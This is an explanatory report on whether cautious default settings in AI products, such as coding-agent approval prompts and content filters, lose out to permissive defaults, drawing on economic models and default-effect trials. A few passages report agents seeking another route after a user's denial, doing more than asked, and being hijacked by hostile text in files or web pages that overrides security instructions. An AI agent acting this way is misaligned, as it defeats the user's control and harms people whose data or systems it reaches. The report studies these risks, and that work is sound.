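# Whether safe default settings lose to permissive defaults in competitive AI products

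## What default settings are and how a safe one can lose

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer to complete programming tasks. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic wrote in a March 2026 engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that this kept users safe but required a lot of clicking. In OpenCode, a rival product, every agent starts with permission to take any action inside or outside the project folder, according to the product's documentation, *Permissions*. The one exception is reading a .env file, where programmers tend to keep passwords and access keys. This still requires the user's consent.

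A default setting is the configuration a product has if the user changes nothing. A safe (or conservative) default limits what the product does, to lower the chance of harm, and the user may loosen it. A permissive default allows more speed, access or content and leaves it to the user to add limits. A few lines in a settings file would make a product with one kind of default behave much like a product with the other, but users who never open that file get the default. The worry is that vendors who ship safe defaults will lose to vendors who ship permissive ones, and that vendors who expect this will stop shipping safe defaults at all.

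### What a default can govern

Some defaults determine what a model will answer. The Gemini API, through which Google sells developers access to its Gemini models, has adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and attempts to get round the filters. Each filter has a threshold that runs from "Off" to "Block most". According to Google's *Safety settings*, the default is "Off" on Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google still blocks certain material, such as content that endangers children, at every setting. The model can also decline requests itself, and Google gives the model's "inherent safety" as its reason for leaving the filters off by default.

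Other defaults decide what an agent may do without asking, as with Claude Code and OpenCode, and vendors set them differently. Snowflake, a data company, ships a coding agent that asks before new or risky actions, and Snowflake's *Permission modes* recommends this setting for everyday use. Another agent, Pi, runs without routine approval prompts. According to AI Engineer's (2026) summary of a conference, Pi's author, Zechner, defended this choice there because he does not think repeated confirmations are a sufficient security model. A developer may therefore choose a permissive default because they doubt that approval prompts protect users well enough, and not to satisfy impatient customers.

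Other defaults decide who can reach the software over a network. Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own computer, initially listens only at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself, so other machines cannot connect. The user can open it to the network by changing one setting. Similarly, when an agent takes orders by chat message or email, someone has to decide whose messages the agent will act on. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the component that controls this, called the gateway, which may accept only paired devices or listed accounts.

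Users notice some of these defaults more than others. They can see a refusal, and an approval prompt may appear dozens of times a day, but most people won't notice a default network address until they try to connect from a second device. If safe defaults lose because they annoy people, safe network defaults should last longest.

### Three ways of losing

A vendor can lose customers because of a safe default. For example, a programmer who is tired of approving a coding agent's commands might cancel the subscription and switch to a product that runs commands without approval. Showing that this happens requires evidence that users move from the cautious product to the more permissive one, and that they move because of the setting. Sales figures cannot establish the reason, because coding agents also differ in price and in the quality of the underlying model. The best evidence would be an experiment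 in which a vendor gave a stricter default to a random share of its new customers and compared how many in each group were still paying some months later. A jump in cancellations right after a vendor tightened a setting would be weaker evidence.

A safe default can also lose when customers stay but switch it off. The vendor keeps its revenue, but the safe default applies to fewer and fewer sessions. The relevant measure is retention, the share of users who keep the default they received, which can be calculated from usage logs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes roughly comparable figures. For example, a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, in which the agent acts without approval prompts or automated checks. This is a share of sessions rather than users, so a small number of people who open many sessions a day could account for much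 of it.

The last possibility is vendor retreat, where the vendor loosens or replaces its own safe default after release. Dated copies of the documentation are enough to show this. In July 2024, Google's default was to block anything its Gemini filters rated as having a medium or higher probability of being unsafe, and its testing site did not let developers turn the filters off completely. By November 2025, Google had changed the default to "Block none" for its newer stable models. The default is now "Off". A product that began permissive can also become more permissive. OpenCode's first version asked before the agent touched anything outside the folder where the user had started it, and refused to read .env files. The second version stopped asking about outside folders and asked before reading .env files instead of refusing.

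Such records don't establish the motive. Google credits safer models. Anthropic, which replaced its ask-first default in August 2026, cites users who approve nearly everything and a replacement, auto mode, that it considers safer. Its announcement compares auto mode with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, but only to argue that auto mode resists attacks better. Neither company says that competition drove the change, and neither would have much reason to say so. Attributing a change to competition would require more evidence, such as a loosening soon after a competitor's launch or internal messages about lost customers. A vendor can also abandon a setting without reducing safety, if the replacement protects people better in practice.

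The three can also hide one another. If a safe setting is easy to turn off, annoyed customers have no need to leave, so departures may be low even when very few users keep the setting on. If a vendor expects trouble and loosens the default before launch, there will be no departures, switching off or retreat to observe, because the safe default never reached the market. The absence of visible losses is therefore rather weak evidence that safe defaults are doing well.

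### Shipped settings, settings in use, and outcomes

Ollama is closed to the network when installed, but that default did not keep many machines off the internet. In *Silent Brothers*, security researchers at SentinelLABS report that an internet scan they ran with the company Censys found 175,108 separate Ollama hosts in 130 countries that outsiders could reach. Nearly half had tool-calling switched on, according to the researchers' comments in The Hacker News (2026), which means that the model could run code or contact other systems. These figures don't show what share of users kept the safe default, because the scan could not detect installations that stayed closed. Some owners may also have opened theirs on purpose and with other protection in place.

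Some users also tighten their settings. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), an interview and observation study of developers who use AI coding assistants, found several who had cut back their agents' permissions on their own initiative. One became alarmed during the session when he realised the agent could run scripts on his machine. Another wrote a configuration file to constrain the agent before he began the task. A study of this kind cannot establish how common such users are.

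A company's administrators can set Claude Code's starting mode for the whole organisation, so the default a programmer sees at work may be the employer's choice rather than Anthropic's. The word "default" can also be confusing, because in the settings file it is still the name of the older ask-first mode, which remains available. Current versions start ordinary terminal sessions in auto mode, in which a classifier (a second model that reviews actions) decides in the user's place whether most risky actions may proceed.

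A safe setting does not guarantee a safe outcome. An approval prompt protects the user only if the user reads it and sometimes answers no. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports interviews and a survey in which software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts, growing less careful over time and skipping the review when a deadline was near. An approval given that way is weak evidence that the action was safe, or even that the person trusts the agent. Anthropic's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, as Anthropic says, so the figure does not prove that users are inattentive.

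Even a carefully considered denial offers limited protection. Participants in the same study had seen agents do more than they were asked while staying within the permissions they had been granted, and according to the study, agents are built to look for another route after a denial. Pirch and colleagues tested four popular personal agents, including OpenClaw, and found that several protection mechanisms failed even against attackers of modest ability. This is partly because the agents keep some of their security rules as written instructions to the model, which later text can override.

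A looser setting may also do less harm than it appears to. Google's filters score how likely content is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm would be, so a strict threshold could block mild material and let something severe through. If the newer models do decline more dangerous requests themselves, turning the filters off may have changed little. Determining whether it did would require testing what the old and new combinations of model and filter let through, since the documentation alone is not enough.

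### Safety cost and external harm

Safety cost is the usefulness, speed or measured performance given up for a safer setting. Researchers also call it the alignment tax or safety tax. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the ask-first default was safe but kept users from starting a large task and walking away. Similarly, Pirch and colleagues write that the versions of personal agents built for security usually have fewer features and tighter restrictions.

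External harm is harm to people who neither bought nor configured the product. A coding agent that publishes a customer database harms the customers, whereas one that deletes its owner's only copy of a project harms the owner. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery among the documented misuses of AI, and add that systematic data on how often these happen remain limited.

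A safe default often protects someone other than the person who bears its drawbacks. A buyer may well accept some delay to protect his own files, but he has much less reason to accept it to protect strangers, who have no say in which product he buys. These strangers also cannot rely on the law everywhere, because most risk-management measures in the industry are still voluntary.

### Why people disagree about the answer

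One view is that safe defaults lose because users notice being asked for permission every few minutes but don't see the disasters this prevents. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, a talk to Claude Code enthusiasts in San Francisco, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) said that turning off the permission prompts made the agent feel like "a completely different product", one that could work through hard problems while he had breakfast. He then argued that nobody should run it that way, because hostile text in a web page or file can hijack an agent. The audience cheered the advice to turn the prompts off but not the advice to keep them. Enthusiasts are not representative of ordinary users, but Willison still wanted the looser mode even though he understood the danger better than most people. This suggests that better information alone would not keep users on an irritating default.

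The opposing view is that safe defaults hold because most people keep the settings they are given. Experiments in many areas outside AI have measured this default effect, which is the rise in the share of people who end up with an option because it was preselected. If the effect carries over to AI products, a vendor that ships safe defaults can expect many of its users to keep them. But people keep permissive defaults for the same reason, so OpenCode users who change nothing go on working without permission prompts. The default effect also bears on what people do after they choose a product and much less on which product they choose, so it alone cannot refute the argument that safe defaults lose customers.

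The result may depend on who bears the harm and on whether vendors can make safety less of a burden. There is some reason to hope they can. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that prompts in Claude Code fell by 84% when the agent could run commands freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what those commands can reach. Willison recommends sandboxes too. But they help only if someone sets them up correctly, and Anthropic has described its own as safe but high-maintenance. The same paper held that screening each action by its risk was the only approach that promised both few interruptions and strong security, and that no product had adopted it. Anthropic's auto mode, which was already available in March and became the default for most plans in August, looks like a counterexample.

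Safeguards like these, which barely inconvenience the user, would mostly help where the buyer is also the person who would be harmed. A programmer will probably accept a check that protects his own disk if it hardly slows him down. But better engineering won't make a limit on creating sexual images of strangers more acceptable to a customer who wants those images, because the limit blocks exactly what he wants.

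## What economic models predict about safe and permissive defaults

Suppose a coding agent's permissive setting saves its user $20 worth of time a week compared with a safe setting that stops to ask for permission. It also carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each week of an accident, such as publishing a customer database, that costs the user $5,000 and other people $20,000. These figures are hypothetical.

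The permissive setting is worth $20 a week to the user before accidents, which on average cost the user $5 a week and other people $20. The user therefore gains $15 a week from the setting, while the user and other people together lose $5. A self-interested user who fully understands the risk will still choose it, so a vendor who wants their business has a reason to offer it.

A user prefers the permissive setting whenever it saves more than $5 a week, their own expected loss. But it does more harm than good overall whenever it saves less than $25, the expected loss to everyone. The $20 saving falls between the two, so users choose the permissive setting even though it does net harm. If it saved $30, the permissive setting would be better overall. If a vendor made the safe setting so quick that loosening it saved only $4, users would keep it out of self-interest.

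### Changing one assumption at a time

| What changes | User's weekly gain from the permissive setting | Everyone's weekly gain | What the user chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $15 | −$5 | Permissive |
| The user bears the whole loss | −$5 | −$5 | Safe |
| The vendor pays for harm to others and adds the cost to the price of the permissive setting | −$5 | −$5 | Safe |
| The user notices the speed but not the risk | $15, though it looks like $20 | −$5 | Permissive |

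If the user bears the whole $25,000 loss, their interests match everyone's and the safe setting wins.

Vendor liability gets the same result through the price. A vendor who expects to pay $20 a week for harm to others can charge $20 more for the permissive setting, which turns the user's $15 gain into a $5 loss. This works only if the vendor can charge different prices for different settings. If everyone pays the same price, each user still gains $15 by loosening the setting, and the vendor has to remove the option or pay for the harm. Victims must also be able to collect. If they recover half their losses, the extra charge is $10 and the permissive user is still $5 ahead. Users would be better off with the safe setting only if victims recovered more than three quarters of their losses.

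Inattention alone doesn't change the user's choice, because the user would have chosen the permissive setting anyway. It matters when the user bears the whole loss, because a user who sees a $20 saving and no risk will still choose the permissive setting and lose $5 a week on average. Users would learn this slowly from experience, since about 95% of them would go a year without an accident. Making the vendor liable works better in this case, because even an inattentive user can see a higher price.

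### Harm to strangers and the question of who pays

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) argues that insecure systems result at least as much from bad incentives as from bad technology. Anderson's illustration, borrowed from the economist Hal Varian, is that computer owners might spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop attackers using their machines against Amazon or Microsoft. The permissive user in the earlier example likewise ignores the $20 loss because it falls on others.

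Anderson also gave evidence that liability changes behaviour. When American customers disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove them wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. The countries differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of liability, but it describes what real companies did.

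It is less clear who would pay for an AI accident. Bengio and colleagues point out that victims can already sue AI companies under ordinary law, but that harms are hard to trace to a particular design choice. The model's developer, the company that built the application, the organisation that deployed it and the user may all share responsibility, and each can blame the others. In the example, these difficulties would reduce the share of losses that victims recover, perhaps to well below three quarters.

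Bengio and colleagues also warn that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival. Anderson explained that an early lead in software can become permanent because some products become more valuable as more people use them, which economists call a network effect, and because customers find it costly to switch later. Under these conditions, Anderson thought it perfectly rational to ship a product early and fix it in a later version.

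He also argued that platforms are permissive because an operating system needs other companies to write programs for it, and strict security makes their work harder. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with administrator privileges or similarly dangerous ones, so the controls often did nothing. A vendor of AI agents that wants outsiders to build extensions may be tempted to choose permissive defaults for the same reason, even if its own users would tolerate stricter ones.

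### When buyers cannot judge a safeguard

In the models so far, the user could know the odds. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, considered what happens when only the seller knows a product's quality. His main example was used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay the same for either, which is too little for the owner of a good car. Good cars leave the market, the average quality falls, and buyers offer even less.

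In his formal version, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value any car at one and a half times what its owner does, so sales would benefit both sides. But at a price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. The average car for sale is then worth p/2 to its owner and 3p/4 to a buyer. Since this is less than p at any price, nobody buys.

Vendors may drop a worthwhile safeguard if buyers can't verify it. Suppose a careful vendor spends $3 per user each week on a check that reduces the user's own expected loss from $5 to $1. A buyer who could verify this would pay up to $4 for it. If half the vendors who advertise such a check don't have one, a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay only $2. The careful vendor then loses $1 per user each week and has a reason to drop the check, which makes the remaining claims less believable.

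Akerlof's argument explains why a vendor might not earn anything by making accidents rarer. It doesn't explain permissive defaults very well, because users can easily see whether an agent asks before it acts, though they can't see how often a classifier misses a dangerous command. By this argument, the market could therefore favour a vendor who keeps a reassuring but ineffective prompt over one who spends money on a better classifier.

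Akerlof listed institutions that help, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, as vendor liability does in the example. A brand name lets dissatisfied customers retaliate by no longer buying. But this protects strangers poorly, because someone whose data an agent leaks may not be a customer.

Outside testing might also help, though Anderson was sceptical of how it worked in computer security. Under an older American scheme, the government evaluated products that it would rely on. Under a later European system, vendors paid for the evaluation, and the Common Criteria standards that followed kept this arrangement. Vendors could then look for the most lenient evaluator. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and found the approach unsatisfactory in all of them.

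### Why a safer rival may not correct the mistake

If users notice speed and overlook risk, a vendor with a safer product may not profit from telling them about the risk. Gabaix and Laibson explain why in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*. They study products with an expensive extra that some buyers overlook, such as the ink for a printer. If all buyers reasoned carefully, they would suspect that a hidden price is high, and firms would not hide it. But when some buyers don't think about ink at all, a firm can sell the printer cheaply and recover the money later on ink.

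An honest competitor that educates those buyers may gain no customers, because a buyer who learns what the ink costs may do best by buying the cheap printer anyway and finding a substitute for the ink. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". Firms can therefore keep hiding the extra cost even in very competitive markets where advertising is free.

Something similar could happen with agents. If a vendor warns a programmer that a rival's permissive agent is risky, the programmer might keep using that agent in a sandbox rather than switch to a product that asks for approval. The warning would make the programmer safer without helping the vendor.

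A printer company can sell its printers cheaply because it makes money from the ink. A vendor of coding agents doesn't collect the $5,000 that an accident costs its user, so it has no hidden revenue to subsidise the permissive product, and an informed user has less reason to stay with it. So the curse of debiasing is probably weaker for safety settings than for printers.

### Users who accept whatever is preselected

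Bhargava, Kramer and Wipusinawan (2025) model a different kind of inattention. Their main case is the search engine preselected on a phone or in a browser, and they expect preselection to spread to chatbots. An earlier version, *Competition and Innovation by Search Engines in the Presence of Preset Defaults* (2024), models two search engines that compete for users by improving quality and choosing how heavily to monetize those users, for instance through advertising.

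A preselected product gains in two ways. Users who strongly prefer the rival must take the trouble to switch, which always helps the preselected firm. Other users, whom Bhargava and colleagues call "sheep", take whatever is preselected without comparing. Their effect is less straightforward, and they can push both firms towards behaviour that harms competition. The preselected firm, for example, might show more advertisements because it can do so without losing the sheep.

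The results depend heavily on network effects, meaning how much each extra user improves the product for the others. When these effects are strong, the preselected firm can be more confident that spending on quality will win it the market, so the default may lead to a better product. When they are weak or absent, this incentive largely disappears and preselection does more harm.

Hovenkamp (2024) is less reassuring about network effects. In this model, search engines improve as more people use them, so a default can have large effects on competition even when switching is easy. When a dominant platform is the default for a large share of users, consumers are worse off under most plausible conditions, and weaker rivals invest less. It isn't clear which model fits a coding agent. A programmer gains little from other people using the same agent, unless their use helps the vendor improve it or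 attracts people who write extensions.

Both models deal with which product comes preselected and don't directly address how cautious its settings are, but sheep matter for settings too. Suppose that 70 of 100 users are sheep, who keep any setting they receive, and the other 30 choose the permissive one. In the worked example, a safe default leads to losses of $150 a week, because only 30 people loosen it, while a permissive default leads to losses of $500. The vendor may not lose any customers by choosing the safe default, since the 30 can change the setting and the 70 don't compare products. That would change if the 70 chose their agent from reviews that tested each product with its default settings and rewarded the fastest.

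### A model in which competition increases safety

In the models described so far, vendors have several reasons to neglect safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more encouraging result. It models a company that provides a language model to several competing firms, which use it in their own products. The firms might be travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

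The companies move in the following order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in the model's safety.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much to add through safety training of its own.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

Each company considers the later steps when it makes its decision. The provider pays nothing when a chatbot causes an accident, but it still has a reason to invest in safety because firms will pay more for a safer model.

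A firm's cost for each unit it produces is

c = a + b/n^β

Here c includes ordinary production costs and the cost of safety accidents. In the formula, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the penalty for imperfect safety training, n is the amount of useful safety data, and β determines how quickly more data reduces the penalty. For example, if a is $10, b is $4 and β is 0.5, then c is $10.40 with 100 data points and $10.20 with 400. Quadrupling the data halves the remaining penalty, so each further reduction of the same size takes more data.

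The value of n combines the firm's own data with the provider's, which count for less because they are less specific to the firm's task. Each firm has a target for n and makes up any shortfall left by the provider. If the provider contributes a little more, firms contribute correspondingly less, so total safety stays the same until the provider's contribution alone exceeds the target.

Competing firms set this target higher than would maximise the industry's profit. A firm with lower costs takes sales from its rivals, which benefits the firm but not the industry. With five firms whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β again at 0.5, Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm aims for about 1.8 times as much safety data as would maximise their joint profit.

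Even so, with the same numbers, they aim for less than would maximise market welfare, which counts the benefit to consumers plus all the companies' profits but leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. It would take eight firms for the target to exceed the welfare-maximising level. Adding firms also lowers each firm's target in absolute terms, because each earns less and has less to gain from cutting its costs.

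The provider may underinvest even by the standard of industry profit. Its work benefits every firm, but the fees return only part of that benefit to it. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid the provider to do more, but they negotiate separately and this doesn't happen. (Hardware has a similar division of labour, since motherboard makers choose the power limits for processors that Intel supplies.)

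Liability doesn't necessarily increase investment in safety. If a regulator moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees and total safety investment stays the same. New liability increases investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the extra cost mainly reduces profits and may also reduce investment. In the economic model, minimum safety standards never reduce investment, but a strict standard may lead firms not to use AI or the provider to leave the market. A legal minimum for default settings would be similar to such a standard.

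### The trade-off that the model leaves out

Two of Tsoy's assumptions limit how far this result applies to defaults. One is that the model excludes catastrophic risks and covers only smaller errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, that become steadily rarer with more training data. A firm that expects to pay for many small accidents can learn from them and budget for them. It may not foresee a catastrophe, which might bankrupt it long before it had compensated everyone.

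The other assumption is that more safety investment never makes the product less useful. Tsoy supposes that firms have already found the most profitable balance between safety and usefulness, which is part of a, and that extra data only helps the AI model get closer to it. This is reasonable for, say, a classifier's accuracy, because better training can catch more dangerous commands and block fewer harmless ones. But it removes the trade-off between safety and usefulness that default settings involve. An approval prompt takes up the user's time however well the vendor designs it, and the worked example values that time at $20. The firms in the economic model also lose nothing from harm to strangers unless it leads to fines or a damaged reputation.

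Some trade-off between safety and capability is probably unavoidable, so someone has to decide how much capability to give up for safety. An agent that waits for a person to check its plans is slower than one that doesn't. An agent with full internet access, money and more computers can accomplish more but also do more damage. Even testing before release, which finds ordinary faults as well as dangerous ones, eventually takes more staff and computing time than the better performance is worth.

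Anthropic's auto mode also has to trade convenience against safety, because a stricter classifier will stop more harmless commands and a looser one will let more dangerous commands through. Better engineering can reduce the number of harmless commands stopped at a given level of safety, but it doesn't remove the tradeoff.

How much people give up for safety still matters a great deal, because more people will voluntarily accept a small loss than a large one, just as more people pay a 0.1% tax than an 80% one. But a small loss isn't enough if some users still gain from loosening the setting. It therefore also helps if outsiders can check which setting a vendor or user has chosen, because otherwise nobody can enforce a limit.

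### When the permissive default wins

According to these models, a permissive default has the advantage when all of the following hold:

- The speed or access it gives users is worth more to them than the harm they expect to suffer themselves.
- Much of the harm falls on other people, or users don't notice the risk to themselves.
- Neither the vendor nor the user has to pay for most of the harm to others.
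- Buyers choose products partly by how they behave as installed, or an early lead is worth more to the vendor than a safer release.

The last condition matters most when a vendor doesn't let users turn off its limit, because those who dislike the limit can avoid it only by switching to another product.

A safe default does best when the buyer is also the likely victim and understands the danger, or when the vendor has to pay for the harm and can charge more for the riskier setting. It can also survive because many users never change it. The models take the number of such users as given, although it greatly affects the result. In the worked example, a safe default prevents 70% of the loss if 70 in 100 users never change it, but only 10% if 10 do.

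## Experiments on whether people keep the setting they are given

Researchers have measured how many people keep a default in pension plans, social media feeds and sign-in security, but hardly at all in AI products. In two trials by the same regulator, 42% of adults kept a safe default in one and 94% in the other, so no single figure for how many people never change their settings would fit both.

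### How many people read the explanation

In late 2023, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, recruited 3,500 UK adults to try a mock social network called WeConnect. While signing up, they had to choose between "All content types" and "Reduced sensitive content". One group of roughly 700 could click "Learn more" to see what counted as sensitive, but only five people did, according to *How does the design of social media content controls shape users’ choice?* (Shakhina, Skotida and colleagues, 2025). Ofcom offered another 664 people a short tutorial, and 73% skipped it.

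Skipping the explanation didn't seem to leave people worse informed. After browsing, participants classified eight descriptions of posts as sensitive or not and got an average of 5.87 right. A group who had to go through the tutorial did no better than the group who mostly ignored the link. But when the researchers put examples of sensitive content on the same page as the choice, 29% chose the reduced feed, compared with 24% of those who had only the link. Shakhina and colleagues suggest that people already know what sensitive content is but don't think about it while clicking through to the feed. If so, a short warning next to a coding agent's permission setting may influence more users than a page of documentation.

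Few people look for settings later. According to Ofcom's *Behavioural insights to empower social media users* (2024), only 26% of people say they have ever used the tools that control what appears in their feeds. Among those who knew about the tools but hadn't used them, 26% said they didn't have time, 14% found them too complex and 10% couldn't find them. In a second trial on WeConnect, everyone started with "All content types". Only 4% checked the setting without a reminder, compared with 17% to 23% when a pop-up suggested it.

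The participants were members of the public trying out a mock website. Programmers who use coding agents are probably more comfortable with settings, and they have more reason to look for them if an agent keeps interrupting their work.

### How large the default effect is

In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared an opt-in version of a choice, where people had to act to get an option, with an opt-out version, where they got it unless they objected. Preselecting the option raised its uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, the increase averaged about 27 percentage points.

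The results varied widely. Preselection clearly worked in 46 datasets, made no clear difference in ten and backfired in two. Chance differences between samples could explain only about 2% of the variation. There was no sign that leaving failed experiments unpublished had inflated the average. If anything, the missing results seemed to be large effects.

Jachimowicz and colleagues tested three possible reasons why defaults work:

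- **Endorsement:** people take the preselected option as a recommendation.
- **Endowment:** people treat the preselected option as something they already have, and don't want to lose it.
- **Ease:** keeping the preselected option takes less effort than changing it.

Two trained coders rated how strongly each experiment's design was likely to trigger each of these. Default effects were larger where endorsement or endowment was stronger, but ease made no detectable difference. Few of the experiments varied effort much, so it may still matter. Governments and companies sometimes vary it a lot. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement.

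Default effects also tended to be larger for decisions about buying a product or service and smaller for environmental decisions. But all these factors together left most of the variation unexplained, so a vendor can't assume that its own default will have the average effect.

Time to think may also matter. In the four experiments in *The Limits of Defaults*, preselecting the desired option helped most when people decided quickly, and little or not at all when they took longer. Someone setting up a coding agent in a hurry may well accept whatever is preselected. But over a few weeks of approval prompts, the same person has many more chances to reconsider, which an experiment lasting a few minutes won't capture.

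A large default effect doesn't guarantee high retention. Suppose 10% of people choose a safe setting when they have to opt in, and 37% keep it when it is the default. The default effect is 27 points, but 63% of people reject the safe default. If the figures were 70% and 97%, the default effect would be the same, but almost everyone would keep the safe setting.

### The safe default that most adults left

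The result of Ofcom's sign-up trial on WeConnect was close to the first of these cases. The table shows what adults chose depending on which option the researchers had preselected.

| Preselected option | Chose "Reduced sensitive content" | Chose "All content types" |
|---|---|---|
| "All content types" | 15% | 85% |
| Neither | 24% | 76% |
| "Reduced sensitive content" | 42% | 58% |

The share of adults who ended up with the reduced feed was 27 points higher when it was preselected than when the full feed was preselected, which matches the average in the meta-analysis. Yet 58% of adults left the safe default, while only 15% left the permissive one. This is probably because most people already wanted the full feed. When neither option was preselected, 76% chose it.

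Compared with no preselection, the safe default raised the share of people with the reduced feed by 18 points, and the permissive default raised the share with the full feed by 9 to 10 points. But many more people chose the full feed when nothing was preselected, so the safe default could shift more people. It shifted about a quarter of those who would otherwise have chosen the full feed, while the permissive default shifted about two fifths of those who would otherwise have chosen the reduced one. By this measure, the permissive default had the stronger effect.

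The 42% figure is less reliable than the others. The researchers randomly assigned people to the first two conditions in the table, but tested the safe default in a separate experiment after the main trial. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Are content controls the answer to helping people curate their online feeds* therefore treats that result as exploratory. Some of the 18-point gain could come from differences between the people in the two experiments.

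About 88% of participants kept the feed they first chose, although they could switch with a single click after browsing. Each feed contained 24 items, of which 12 were sensitive in the full version and two in the reduced version. In the main trial, 320 people switched from the full feed to the reduced one and 111 switched the other way. Many more people had started with the full feed, so roughly one in eight switched from each group. Participants did not generally move towards the permissive setting, at least over one short session.

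People given the permissive default did not change their minds more often, though Shakhina and colleagues had expected them to, on the theory that many had accepted it without thinking. One explanation is that many users don't care much about this setting and will accept either option.

Children were more willing than adults to keep a safe default. In a trial of 2,403 children aged 13 to 17, which Ofcom reported in 2026, nearly seven in ten kept the setting "Don't recommend harmful content" when it was preselected, while about half chose it when nothing was preselected. The wording may explain some of the difference from adults, because "harmful" sounds worse than "sensitive". Ofcom's *Boosting Children's Safety Online* lists reasons children gave for not using the restriction: 56% wanted to see what was on the platform, and 32% didn't want to miss content that their friends might see.

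### The safe default that almost everyone kept

Ofcom got a very different result when it tested settings for location, messages and connections with other users. Its *Protective defaults for social media platforms* (2026) reports an experiment with 3,201 adults and 5,717 children aged 13 to 17, who took part between December 2025 and January 2026. They scrolled through another mock feed, and after the sixth post a pop-up invited them to review their settings. They couldn't dismiss it for the first five seconds.

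In an experiment run by the research company Verian, the settings page listed nine protections, all switched on. They included blocking direct messages from strangers and hiding the user's location on posts. About 75% of adults looked at the page, and 92% of those who looked kept every protection. Counting the people who never looked, 94% of adults finished with everything on, according to Verian's technical report, *Adults and Under 18s Trial* (2026). The figures for children were almost identical.

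Ofcom also tested whether warnings would persuade more people to keep the protections. Some participants saw a message about the risks beneath each group of settings, and others had to confirm their changes in a pop-up. Neither approach made a clear difference. But only 7% of adults without a warning had turned anything off, so even a very effective warning could have changed little. The trial was also too small to detect an improvement of two or three percentage points.

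This trial can't measure a default effect, because every participant started with the protections on and some might have chosen them anyway. Leaving them on was also not always a considered decision in favour of safety. Among adults who left the messaging protections on, 45% said that on real social media they wanted strangers to be able to message them. People who turned something off also tended to understand the settings better. They correctly answered 76% of the questions about what the settings did, compared with 64% for everyone else.

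Several differences could explain why 94% of adults kept these defaults when only 42% kept the reduced feed:

- The content setting changed what people saw within minutes. The privacy settings changed nothing they could notice, because the mock platform had no messaging and nobody's real location was at stake.
- Everyone had to look at the content choice in order to sign up, but a quarter of adults never opened the privacy page.
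- Changing the content setting took one click. Changing a privacy setting meant opening the page, unticking a box, saving and confirming.

The trials can't separate these explanations. If the first explanation matters most, users of AI products should tend to keep a closed network address, as people kept the privacy settings. They should also tend to loosen a content filter that blocks what they asked for, as people abandoned the reduced feed.

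### Microsoft's default for secure sign-in

Microsoft has tried a safe default on real customers. Multifactor sign-in requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as confirmation on a phone. In 2017, 0.7% of monthly active users of Microsoft's sign-in service for organisations used it. Microsoft made it free for every customer in 2018, and over the next year the figure rose to only 1.8%. *Introducing security defaults* (Weinert, 2020) gave a higher estimate of about 9%, based on the most optimistic measure available, which counted anyone who had ever encountered multifactor sign-in.

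In October 2019, Microsoft began switching on multifactor sign-in for new customer organisations as part of a package called security defaults. More than 80% of new organisations left the package on. Microsoft later extended it to existing customers, and more than 94% of those kept it. By 2023, just over 37% of all users had multifactor sign-in, and security defaults accounted for more than half of that use.

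The difference between the 1.8% and the 80% doesn't measure the effect of the default, because the 1.8% is a share of users and the 80% is a share of organisations. An administrator decides for everyone in an organisation, so a large company that opts out counts once however many employees it has. The rise in the overall share of users is a better guide, but it also has other causes. Microsoft attributes part of the early increase to changes in how people worked during the pandemic.

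The 94% also comes from customers who were especially likely to keep the default. Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, said Microsoft would start with organisations that had never changed their security settings and weren't actively using older programs that the package would block. These customers had shown little interest in the settings and had less to lose from the change.

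Only a few hundred of the first 60,000 or so new organisations to receive the package turned it off, and most of those did so to use Conditional Access, a more advanced tool for setting their own rules. A low retention figure can therefore overstate how many users chose a riskier setting. To know how many did, a vendor would have to record which setting people moved to.

### Why the drop in compromises is not a causal estimate

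Microsoft reported in 2023 that organisations with security defaults had 80% fewer compromises than those without. Weinert gave the same figure in 2022, but compared with all customer organisations, including those with the default. Both comparisons can give a figure of about 80%, but neither shows that the default caused the difference.

Organisations with the package might have had fewer compromises even without multifactor sign-in, because Microsoft didn't choose them at random. They were often newer, smaller and simpler, and the existing customers Microsoft chose first weren't relying on older sign-in methods, which are easier to attack. If Microsoft counted incidents per organisation rather than per account, small organisations would also look safer because they have fewer accounts to break into.

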